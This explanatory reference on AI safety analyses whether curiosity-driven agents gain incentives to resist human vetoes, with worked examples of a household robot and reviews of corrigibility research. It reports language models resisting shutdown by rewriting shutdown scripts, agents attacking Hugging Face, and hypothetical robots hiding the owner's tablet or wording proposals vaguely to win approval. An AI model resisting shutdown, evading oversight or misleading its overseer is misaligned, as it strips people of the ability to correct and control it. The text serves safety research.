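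The misleading statements also became nearly twice as damaging to shoppers' choices, while the weasel words no longer did measurable harm. "Practise with kitchen containers" is closer to the misleading statements, because it is true but leaves out the boiling water. Liang and colleagues used another AI to classify the answers, and its judgments only partly matched people's. The models had also been trained on a great deal of text about people beforehand, so the experiment can't show what a learner without that knowledge would do.

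An agent may not need that knowledge to get past a filter. The agent that came to defeat a learned action filter in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) had learned only by playing video games.

Researchers could test for the same effect in the household robot by recording how it describes a fixed set of goals as training continues. One group of robots would have owners who respond to the wording, and a comparison group would have owners who approve 65 per cent of proposals regardless of wording. If only the first group's descriptions become vaguer, the cause is probably that approval depends on wording. The owner may also learn to distrust vague descriptions, but the robot still does better by using them as long as she approves them more than 40 per cent of the time.

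### When credit reaches the next veto

Designers can also restore the third condition directly by giving the agent a longer horizon. In Camera Dropbox, agents became more likely to block the camera as Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the period over which the agents optimised reward. But when the approval signal was noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A designer with an unreliable overseer therefore has a reason to lengthen the horizon, even though doing so gives the agent more opportunity to exploit the overseer.

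A learned world model, which predicts what will follow each choice, can also extend the horizon. In the earlier Q-learning example, hiding the tablet used up one session and then raised progress from 0.20 to 0.30 per session. For a selector that uses a world model to plan three sessions ahead, hiding the tablet and leaving it alone both yield 0.60. If it plans four sessions ahead, hiding the tablet yields 0.90, compared with 0.80 for leaving it alone. The robot may not need to have hidden the tablet before, because the model could learn the connection if a towel once fell over the tablet and the refusals stopped.

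As in that example, a learner whose data include only the goals the robot practised would miss the refusals. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can use the assumptions in a learning algorithm to keep an agent from taking account of parts of its environment. But this may be difficult with a model that learns to predict everything the robot's camera records, including the owner tapping "no".

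The policy can also acquire a longer horizon if its value function continues from one attempt to the next. Suppose the robot is about to place the last cup on a stack, for a reward of 1. It could first spend two steps pushing the tablet out of sight. If it does, it will reach its next goal 20 steps after finishing the stack. If it doesn't, a refusal will delay that second reward to 30 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are

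$$0.99^2\,(1 + 0.99^{20}) \approx 1.78 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + 0.99^{30} \approx 1.74.$$

The robot therefore gets a higher return by pushing the tablet away. If the return ended with the current attempt, it would be 1 for leaving the tablet where it is and 0.98 for making the detour to push it away.

Non-episodic novelty returns, like those Burda and colleagues used to train their exploring agents, remove the same boundary. How much this matters depends on the discount factor. If the next veto is 500 steps away, a reward that depends on that veto keeps less than 1 per cent of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$ but about 61 per cent at $\gamma = 0.999$.

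A one-step learner can also acquire a long horizon if the reward for each step counts later results. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to grant the loans. They built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, while short-sighted training did not. But when they scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, the model learned to hide nationality in its summaries again. Similarly, a selector that learns from one choice at a time could learn to hide the tablet if its designer scored each choice by the robot's total progress over the next hundred sessions.

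Researchers could look for this pressure before the robot acts on it. They could compare the robot's value estimates for two scenes that differ only in whether the tablet is visible, then repeat the comparison with the decoy. A higher value when the real tablet is hidden, but not when the decoy is, would suggest that the robot has learned to connect the tablet with later reward. For a planner, they could compare the returns its world model predicts. An outer loop could still favour hiding the tablet without this showing up in either estimate, so researchers would also need to watch what the robots do.

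## What do language-model agents show?

A language model starts with far more knowledge than a household robot with a one-step selector, which may never learn that its owner's tablet is connected to refusals. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. That collection includes accounts of managers turning down requests, stories about robots fighting to stay switched on, and manuals for scripts that shut computers down. The model can draw on all of this in a new task.

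A short training horizon therefore offers less protection when the agent is a language model. It still keeps a curiosity reward from reinforcing attempts to hide the tablet, but the model could work out within a single answer that hiding the tablet would lead to fewer refusals. It could then hide the tablet for another reason, such as an instruction to finish a task. The owner would still lose access to the tablet, even though the four-part test used so far would not attribute this resistance to the curiosity reward.

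### How far ahead training looks

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe how reinforcement learning applies to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). An episode is one complete response. The reward usually arrives only at the end, and the discount factor is usually 1, so a delayed reward keeps its full value. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away would keep only about 0.004 per cent. A model trained this way can learn to protect the rest of its current task from interruption, though it gets no credit for what happens in the next task.

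Interruptions affect the usual algorithms too. Yang and colleagues find that research on language models concentrates on policy-gradient methods that learn from the full return of each response, while value-based methods such as Q-learning remain largely unexplored. We infer that the proofs that Q-learning ignores an overseer's interventions apply to few language models. If a response loses its reward because of an interruption, that loss affects the policy-gradient update.

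### Thirteen models and a shutdown notice

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials testing how thirteen models respond to a shutdown. Each model worked at the command line of an isolated computer, where it had to fetch and solve simple maths problems one at a time, then submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request for a problem would shut the machine down. It could request the problem anyway and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script, for example by rewriting it.

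*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the prompt added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

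Schlatter and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt than in the user's prompt. The system prompt comes before anything the user writes, and developers can use it for standing instructions. The highest rate of interference recorded despite an explicit instruction against it was 97 per cent.

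BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week project from a course on AI safety, repeated part of the experiment with a smaller model, o4-mini. With the instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23 per cent of 1,000 runs in the original study. The basic effect reappeared, but 100 runs are too few to conclude much from the difference in rates.

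The experiment shows that a model can disable a stop control without further training in the environment containing the control. But it doesn't show that developers trained any of the thirteen models on novelty or learning progress, so we can't use it to determine what those rewards do.

Shutdown also disrupted the task much more than most vetoes would. The answers were due at the end, so stopping early left the whole task incomplete. If a person vetoes a practice goal, the agent can still choose another.

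### Self-preservation, task completion or confusion

The models may have resisted because they tend to preserve themselves, because training gave them a strong drive to finish tasks, or because their instructions conflicted. Google DeepMind researchers tried to separate these explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using a similar environment and mainly the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including pausing to save answers. This measure is stricter than Schlatter and colleagues', so the rates are not comparable.

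| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and it should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and the model itself will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. With the clearer wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in about 500 runs each, as did o4-mini in 100 runs by BlueDot. Full compliance in 1,000 runs makes a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent unlikely for that exact prompt, but is weak evidence about other prompts. The Google DeepMind researchers found that clarified prompts from the original study worked less well than their own.

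Threatening a model with replacement did not change the result. This is the best evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, since the threat should have triggered one. The other tests don't distinguish a drive to finish tasks from confusion about instructions. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task removes both the conflict between instructions and the risk that shutdown will stop the model from finishing. A clear order to put shutdown first could resolve a model's confusion, or it could outweigh a drive to finish.

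Gemini's written reasoning supports both explanations. When it failed to comply after an advance warning, it always wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge, compared with 33 per cent of failures without the warning. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle.

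In the comments on the post, a critic objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what theories of instrumental convergence predict, since they hold that agents with many different goals will find the same means useful. On this view, the clearer instructions outweighed the instrumental reasoning but did not remove it. One of the researchers replied that a narrow version of the idea, in which shutdown happens to block the task at hand, is enough to explain the results. He argued that the results give no evidence that training has taught models to preserve themselves in general.

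An owner who vetoes a goal halfway through a larger task creates the same conflict as the shutdown notice. A model that puts too much weight on following its instructions might circumvent the veto even if it has no goal of self-preservation.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but gives four reasons not to infer that they would do so when the result would be catastrophic. The task could not cause serious harm, this was a single study of a single task, Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance, and clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the follow-up. His point about Grok 4 seems too strong, given o4-mini's 23 per cent resistance rate with the instruction in the system prompt. The other three reasons also limit what we can infer from the study about vetoes.

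A closer test would replace the shutdown notice with a message from the owner forbidding the current set of problems and offering another of equal length that counts just as much. If a drive to complete any task explains the original result, models should usually accept the exchange, but they should resist if the drive is to finish the particular task they have started.

### Can models derive the incentive themselves?

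In the test described earlier, Clark chose eight language models, each from a different developer, and used none of the paper's vocabulary in the prompt. Clark set three criteria before running the test. An answer had to conclude that possible intervention lowers the agent's expected success, reach that conclusion without relying on what the goal is, and infer that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging.

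In the pilot, no model met all three criteria, because the scoring for one of them required an explicit remark that the goal's content didn't matter. The models had no reason to say this, since all of them had reasoned about an unspecified goal. Clark reported this result, changed how he scored that criterion, and corrected the wording that had led three models to stop before the last step.

In the main test, Clark asked each of eight models ten times and received 79 answers. The loss appeared in 76 of them, the independence from the goal's content in 78, and the incentive in 60. Six models met all three criteria in most of their answers. Clark had decided in advance to call the argument derivable if at least six did so. Scoring hedged statements more leniently would have raised the count to eight. Of the two models that fell short, OpenAI's often hedged the incentive, and some of DeepSeek's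 answers broke off before reaching it.

The models may have recalled the argument instead of deriving it. Eleven answers used terms from the safety literature, such as "corrigible", though none named an author. Seven of the eight models also have hidden reasoning. The difference hardly matters to an overseer, because in both cases the model has access to the argument without any training on vetoes.

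Clark's premises exclude the case that matters most for a learning-progress agent, in which a veto doesn't reduce its reward because other goals are just as good. A useful follow-up would be to give a model the example of the household robot with ten goals and time for five, and ask what two vetoes change. If the model still inferred an incentive to resist oversight, it would be repeating a familiar argument where it doesn't apply.

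### Models that set their own tasks

Some language models are trained with a reward that resembles learning progress. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a single model both to propose coding tasks and to solve them, without human-written problems. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. A Python interpreter runs the program to check that the task is valid and the answer is right.

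The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the solver's success rate over several attempts, the proposer receives

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer earns 0.875 when one attempt succeeds and 0.125 when seven do. Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward and intend it to reflect how much the model will improve by practising the task. But the formula measures the solver's competence at one moment, not how much it improves. If a program scrambled its input so thoroughly that the solver could only guess whether the output was 0 or 1, the proposer would earn about 0.5 each time, although the solver would learn nothing. Prediction-error rewards have the same weakness when an agent faces a noisy television.

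Vetoing one program would reduce this proposer's reward very little, because it can write another of similar difficulty. Banning a whole type of program would reduce its reward more if the remaining types had all become too easy or stayed too hard. Absolute Zero has no human who approves tasks, so these points about vetoes are this reference's own inferences.

It does have an automatic filter, and a proposal that fails it earns −1. Any accepted task earns at least 0, so passing the filter always raises the proposer's reward by at least 1. The filter uses Python to check what a program does, so persuasive wording can't change the result. If a designer replaced the filter with a human reviewer and kept the penalty, the proposer would have an immediate reason to make its tasks sound acceptable, as in the earlier example of the vaguely worded kettle practice.

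Absolute Zero also weakens the separation between an autotelic agent's goal selector and its policy, because one network both proposes tasks and solves them. In the household robot, the selector and the policy were each limited to their own job. In Absolute Zero, whatever the network learns about manipulating files or code as a solver is available when it proposes tasks. The two roles still receive separate rewards, so the proposer gets no direct credit for approvals of later tasks.

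When Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Llama3.1-8b, the model occasionally wrote reasoning that they found concerning. They call this an "uh-oh moment" and say it shows the need for safety-aware training. It is a warning sign, but "occasionally" leaves the rate unclear, and writing concerning reasoning is different from trying to weaken oversight. The observation also doesn't show whether the learnability reward caused the reasoning or whether the model would have written similar things before training.

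### What later systems reward

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) places several such methods in one framework, in which a challenger writes problems and a solver answers them. The methods differ mainly in how they reward each role. Systems from autumn 2026 differ in how much would be lost to a veto and in what a proposer could do about one.

*CompassPlay* (2026) addresses the weakness in the learnability reward. It points out that a task's success rate doesn't establish how much training on it would help the solver. Its proposer instead earns a reward for tasks that would move the solver in a useful direction. If $\mathbf{g}_\tau$ is the direction in which training on task $\tau$ would change the solver's parameters, and $\mathbf{g}_{\text{ref}}$ is the direction that would improve its performance on a set of reference problems, the score is the cosine of the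 angle between them:

$$\frac{\mathbf{g}_\tau \cdot \mathbf{g}_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert \mathbf{g}_\tau \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{g}_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

A score near 1 means that a small training step on the task should also help with the reference problems, and a score of 0 means that the step should have no effect on them. This score is closer to true learning progress than a success rate is, but it ignores the size of the improvement. We infer that a proposer rewarded this way loses no reward when a task is forbidden if another task gives a training step in the same direction.

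*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a simple novelty rule. Its proposer suggests changes to a reference configuration, and a suggestion that repeats an earlier one from the same group earns at most zero. The system identifies repeats by comparing the changes themselves, so rewording an old suggestion doesn't make it new. A proposer under this rule has little to gain from resubmitting a vetoed idea, but each veto leaves it with fewer ideas that can still earn a reward.

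In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores an interactive environment before it builds a task with several steps and checkpoints. With 4-billion-parameter models, this method beat the strongest rival self-play method by about 19 points in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. Although this result concerns ability, the design also matters for oversight. A proposer that can open drawers and move objects before writing a task could, in principle, move the tablet, which gives it more ways to influence its reviewer than a proposer that can only write the task.

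MAGELLAN, the small language-model agent built by Gaven and colleagues, rewards measured changes in competence more directly than any of these systems. A designer cannot get the same behaviour simply by asking a general-purpose model to choose its own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that such models choose differently from people, so their choices need testing before anyone treats them as a substitute for human curiosity.

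### Curiosity bonuses for text

Designers can also add a curiosity bonus to a language model's task reward. Yang and colleagues list intrinsic motivation as one way to make language models explore, alongside methods such as sampling less predictable words and choosing training problems in a helpful order.

The standard bonuses need adapting, which follows from how Yang and colleagues define the states and actions. Every state contains the full text so far, so a response almost never returns to an earlier one, and a raw count bonus would pay about 1 for every token. A bonus for failing to predict the next state has the opposite problem. Once the model has chosen a token, the next state is simply the old text with that token added. A forward model can predict this with certainty, so the reward is

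$$-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = -\log 1 = 0.$$

Prediction error is uninformative when a language model works without tools, so a useful novelty bonus must measure something else, such as whether a whole solution differs from earlier ones. With tools, prediction error becomes informative because the model can't fully predict what a website will return or how a person will reply.

If the bonus counts only within one response, a veto between tasks gives the model no training signal, while an interruption partway through can make it lose the rest of the bonus. If returns carried over from one task to the next, as they do for game-playing agents, a veto between tasks could also reduce the bonus. There appears to be no published test of whether a curiosity bonus makes a language model more likely to resist either kind of intervention.

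### Tracing behaviour back to a reward

The closest safety measurement comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which evaluated Absolute Zero models before and after self-training and found that safety declined in every one. The researchers also ran the official training procedure themselves for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models to track the change over time. The results are a reason for concern about self-training, but the researchers did not test how the models respond to vetoes. The before-and-after comparison also does not isolate the effect of the learnability reward, since further training on code might erode earlier safety training regardless of who chose the problems.

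The same difficulty arises with real incidents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how an automated scorer worked. Nothing published appears to tie the attack to exploration rewards, and the investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that a thorough search for causes would need access to training data, and that it would help to remove parts of that data and see how the behaviour changes.

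Researchers could apply the same method to a model that proposes its own tasks. They would train three copies for the same number of updates, one with a learnability reward, one with a novelty bonus and one on randomly chosen tasks. Each copy would then propose tasks to a reviewer, who would record her refusals in a file that the model can edit, next to a similar file that has no effect. If all three copies edited the list of refusals equally often, the cause would probably be their shared pretraining or task training in general. If the copies trained with the learnability reward or novelty bonus edited it more often, and mainly when no equally rewarding task was left, the intrinsic reward would be the likelier cause.

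## Can a veto be made neutral or useful to the agent?

If an experiment traced resistance to a curiosity reward, designers would have a reason to change how a refusal affects that reward. They could try to make a veto neutral, so that the agent earns as much after a refusal as after an approval. They could also try to make it useful, so that the agent does better with an owner who can refuse than without one. Most of the methods come from research on shutdown. Their application to vetoes on practice goals and the calculations for the household robot are this reference's own.

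### Filtering goals before selection

The simplest method is to have the software delete forbidden goals from the menu before the selector sees it. The owner lists these goals, and the selector computes learning progress only over the rest. The robot never proposes the kettle, so it has no refusal to avoid and gains nothing by rewording a proposal. If the robot can't reach or influence the list, none of its actions can make vetoes less likely, which removes the second condition for resistance.

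The veto still lowers the robot's return. In the earlier example with 1,000 steps, the robot loses 20 per cent when its owner forbids two of its ten goals. A designer could instead reward average competence over the permitted goals. The robot then scores 10/10 without the list and 8/8 with it, so the vetoes are neutral. But with 500 steps it masters five goals either way, and scores 5/10 without the list and 5/8 with it. A selector that plans ahead would gain by getting the owner to forbid goals the robot has no time to master.

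Filtering out forbidden goals also prevents the robot from reaching whatever those goals would have led to, as when a veto on gripping blocked three other goals. It works better for a robot that chooses from a fixed set of goals than for one that invents its own. An owner who forbids "pour from the kettle" has not forbidden "fill the teapot", so she has to keep extending her list of forbidden goals as the robot invents new ones.

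### Leaving refusals out of the data

The software can also let the robot propose any action, then delete refused proposals from the robot's training data. This targets the third condition, that the learning rule credits an action with the approvals that follow it. The method works for learners that ignore interventions, but an outer loop or a world model can restore this credit.

The robot explores its permitted goals as before, but the owner has more to do. In the earlier example with three goals, if the software doesn't record her refusals, a selector that draws goals in proportion to their estimated progress keeps proposing the kettle 55 per cent of the time. She then has to refuse an average of 1.2 proposals before each session, and may approve one because she is tired of refusing.

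### Paying the agent for what it loses

One aim of the methods in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) is to make an agent behave as if an event could never happen, which the paper calls "effective disbelief". Another is to let rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change how likely it is. The two aims are closely related. Everitt and colleagues report a result of Armstrong's that ignoring an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to being indifferent to it.

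Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from an AI that people can blow up if it turns against them. The threat alone only gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator, so he asks what would happen if the AI did not care about the explosion. The proposal is to compensate the agent for what it loses. If $U_X$ is its utility when nobody intervenes and $U_Y$ its utility when somebody does, the designer adds to $U_Y$ the amount

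$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_X \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_Y \mid a].$$

The robot gets a reward of 0.30 from an approved session with the kettle and 0.20 from the best substitute, so it receives an extra reward of 0.10 for each refusal. The veto then no longer lowers the robot's return, which removes the first condition.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study an agent that acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. They prove that if the agent gets too little utility from shutdown, it will give up some utility to prevent the button from being pressed, and that if it gets too much, it will give up some to get the button pressed.

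Their proof also shows how much error is tolerable. Let $v$ be the value of an approved session and $c$ the value of a refused one, including the payment. Let $q$ be the chance of approval if the robot does nothing special. Suppose that a trick changes this chance by $\delta$ and makes an approved session worth $\chi$ less. Preventing refusals then pays when

$$c < v - \chi - \frac{q\chi}{\delta},$$

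and by the same reasoning, provoking them pays when

$$c > v + \frac{(q-\delta)\chi}{\delta}.$$

With $v = 0.30$, $q = 0.4$, $\delta = 0.3$ and $\chi = 0.02$, the agent gains from neither trick as long as a refused session is worth between 0.253 and 0.307. Any extra reward between about 0.053 and 0.107 for a refused session achieves this. The range narrows as the tricks take less effort, and if they take none, only 0.10 works.

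A robot rewarded too much for a veto might describe harmless goals in alarming words to get one. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded too much for shutdown could even do deliberate harm so that its programmers press the button. Goldstein (2024) argues in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that this problem is not so serious for an AI designed to want shutdown. Vetoes may be a harder case, because a shutdown happens once, while a robot could seek a veto at every session.

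Under a learning-progress reward, the designer is likely to overcompensate the robot for refusals, because practice can yield only a limited amount of reward. If the robot's competence with the kettle is 0.4, practice can add at most 0.6. Compensation of 0.10 per refusal exceeds this total at the seventh refusal, so the designer has to stop it at some point. The compensation also has to be the same whatever the robot does next. If the software instead tops up every refused session to 0.30, the robot earns as much for opening the drawer as for stacking cups, and loses its reason to choose the goal that would teach it more.

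Compensating the agent for a veto can also fail if the compensation is calculated from too late a point. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent the reward it would expect once it has reached the place where someone can press the button. The agent can still gain by taking a route that avoids that place. Similarly, if 100 steps of practice yield 0.30 and the owner takes ten steps to answer, the robot loses about 0.03 by asking. Compensation calculated from the moment of refusal doesn't cover that loss, so the robot would still gain by not asking. The paper suggests basing compensation on the reward the agent would get by avoiding shutdown altogether, but the robot would also need compensation for waits that end in approval.

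### Keeping the veto working

Although an indifferent robot has no reason to hide the tablet, it also lacks a reason to look after it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list this among the known gaps in utility indifference. Such an agent need not preserve equipment that only matters during a shutdown, make sure it receives the right instruction, or avoid building other agents that ignore instructions.

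Suppose the robot can add 0.01 to its progress by unplugging the tablet to free a socket for the kettle. It expects 0.30 from the session whether the owner approves, refuses or never sees the question, so it unplugs the tablet. The owner loses the veto, even though a refusal would not have lowered the robot's expected progress.

Carey and Everitt also analyse a partial repair called causal indifference. The agent plans for both answers, as though nothing it did could affect which one it got:

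$$\arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N \mid \text{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S \mid \text{do}(H=0)].$$

Here $H = 1$ means the human lets the agent continue, and $H = 0$ means she tells it to stop. $R^N$ is the normal reward, $R^S$ is a reward for stopping, and "do" means the agent treats the human's answer as fixed from outside. Because the agent has to be able to obey when $H = 0$, it has a reason to keep the stop signal working, but it has no reason to keep the human properly informed. The robot would therefore keep the tablet's "no" button connected but might let the screen that shows its proposals go dark.

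*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It describes an agent that would protect the reward function that makes it obey shutdown commands, and would build successors that obey them too. This behavior depends on several formal conditions and some physical design measures.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes access to the switch a goal in itself. His agent has five separate scores that reward, in order of priority, waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a loss on the safety scores. If a curiosity reward were ranked last, the robot would always lose more than it gained by disabling the tablet, which would remove the fourth condition. However, the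 robot would have to give up any practice that might damage the tablet.

Nayebi's proof requires an upper limit on the task score. The count bonus never exceeds 1, but surprisal has no upper limit, so a designer would have to cap it. An event that the model gave a probability of one in a million yields 13.8. Soares and colleagues had earlier doubted that penalties for blocking the button would work, because an agent that still gains from blocking it will look for ways that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. For example, a robot could hide the tablet behind the bread bin without damaging it. Nayebi's scores for truthfulness and irreversible changes might not penalize this, since the robot has told no lie and can put the tablet back.

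### A veto that saves 100 steps

An owner who forbids practice on the drawer that is glued shut saves the robot time. Suppose the robot also has ten learnable goals that take 100 steps each, and needs 100 steps of pulling to find out that the drawer won't open. With 1,000 steps, it has time to try ten of the eleven goals. If it tries them in random order, it masters 9.09 on average. If the owner vetoes the drawer, it masters all ten, so the veto raises its reward by 10 per cent.

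If the owner vetoes a learnable goal by mistake, the robot masters nine and loses 1 per cent. Vetoing a goal at random makes no difference on average, because the robot has to leave one out anyway. An owner who chooses better than chance therefore raises its reward. With 1,100 steps, however, the robot has time for every goal, so vetoing the drawer no longer helps it and a mistaken veto makes it lose a whole goal.

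A veto can be more useful to the agent when it blocks a goal that would damage it. Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps to learn ten goals that take 100 steps each, and one of them, lifting the heavy iron pan, damages its wrist. If it starts with the pan, it masters that goal but then learns at half speed, so it ends with 5.5 goals' worth of learning. If the owner forbids the pan, it masters the other nine.

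These vetoes reverse the first condition, but the robot might not act on the benefit. A selector that scores goals by their recent progress gives vetoes no credit for the time they save. Even a far-sighted selector has no data on what would have happened with the drawer. To learn that its owner's vetoes help, the robot would have to compare training with and without them, or have a model that predicts the difference.

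### When an agent should let a human decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when an agent benefits from leaving the decision to a human. Their robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. It wants to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what that is. If $U$ is the value of the action to her, switching off is worth 0, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, then the robot's incentive to wait is

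$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

A rational human approves only if $U$ is positive, so $\Delta$ is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. For example, suppose the robot gives kettle practice an 80 per cent chance of being worth 0.3 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −0.5. Acting at once is worth 0.14 on average, and asking an owner who never makes mistakes is worth 0.24. If she makes mistakes at random, asking is still better as long as she is wrong less than about 29 per cent of the time.

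If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, \Pr(C).$$

The slope $\pi'$ measures how much more likely she is to approve as the action gets better, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should therefore defer when it is unsure and her answers are good evidence. If it is certain of her preferences, it should defer only if she is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch.

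A curious agent doesn't maximise its owner's utility, so for this agent we can let $U$ be the extra progress the kettle would yield over its best substitute. If the owner refuses because a child is in the kitchen, her answer doesn't depend on this progress. The slope is then zero, and $\Delta$ is negative unless $\mu$ is zero or she never overrules the robot. When $\Delta$ is negative, the robot does better by not asking. If she tends to forbid the goals that would teach it most, the slope is negative and $\Delta$ is lower still. A robot rewarded only for learning progress would still gain by deferring to her about a glued drawer.

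### Why a better-informed human may hear less

In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption and find that an AI sharing the human's goals may still do best by bypassing her.

In one of their examples, an AI writes code to delete files. It knows whether the code is of type A or type B, and the human knows something about which version of the operating system she has. All six combinations are equally likely. Refusing to run the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following to both of them:

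| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the AI always to ask. She approves on version 2 and refuses on version 1, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, which averages 4/3. Asking about both types would average only 7/6, because she would refuse on version 1.0 and they would miss the +1 for type A.

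Giving the human better information therefore makes the AI defer less in this example, because it allows new combinations of decisions, and the best of these may involve less asking. This holds even if the human infers nothing from the fact that the AI asked. Garber and colleagues also show that always deferring is among the best plans if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, but that limited communication can reduce deference.

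The results assume a single round, identical payoffs and a human whose answers don't reduce the payoff. They don't establish that a household robot would ask less if its owner could see a chart of its progress, but a designer should test this before assuming it wouldn't. Nayebi argues that his agent avoids the effect because it earns its highest-priority score for waiting, no matter how informative the human's answer is.

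### Provoking a refusal to learn from it

A curious robot might also want vetoes because each one teaches it something about its owner. Suppose the owner refuses proposals of a certain kind with a fixed probability, and the robot starts out considering every value of that probability equally likely. The robot can expect to learn about 0.19 from her first answer and about 0.005 from her hundredth, in the same units as surprisal. A reward for learning would therefore soon give it little reason to keep asking.

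If the overseer always refuses, a prediction-error reward fades too. The first refusal has a surprisal of 0.69, the tenth about 0.10 and the hundredth about 0.01. If her answers stay random, the agent keeps receiving reward for prediction error, as it does when it watches a noisy television.

Clear and consistent rules should therefore remove most of the incentive to provoke refusals. The incentive remains if the owner's rules keep changing or if the robot can always invent new kinds of goals to propose. A robot that provokes vetoes isn't resisting them, since it makes them more frequent. The drawback of predictable rules is that by the time refusals no longer interest the robot, it has a good model of when its owner refuses, which a far-sighted selector could use to get around her.

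### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let an agent and a human both learn when the human should step in. At each step, a trained agent proposes an action. A control layer for the agent chooses to "play" or "ask", while the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she oversees. She intervenes on actions rather than vetoing a goal, and she can't overrule an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati exclude forced overrides to study what makes an agent defer by choice.

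The paper's main theorem has two conditions. The first is that the game must be a Markov potential game, meaning that when either side changes its policy, its gain or loss equals the change in a single shared function. The second, called "ask-burden", is that the part of the human's value outside this function doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. If both hold, any switch from "ask" to "play" in some state that benefits the agent leaves the human no worse off. The second condition could fail for an owner who likes to know what her robot is planning, because she benefits from the questions themselves.

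The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward, but this makes the theorem nearly trivial. In the experiments, the shared reward consists mainly of penalties for questions, oversight and unsafe actions. An override that prevents an unsafe action raises the agent's reward, so the first condition for resistance is not met. The designer must specify in advance which actions are unsafe.

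In a gridworld test, researchers put lava on a route the agent had already learned. The simulated human could only pick a random action that avoided the lava. The penalty was 50 for each unsafe action and 0.1 for each question or act of oversight. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. By then, the agent and the human were moving towards intervening on 28 per cent of steps.

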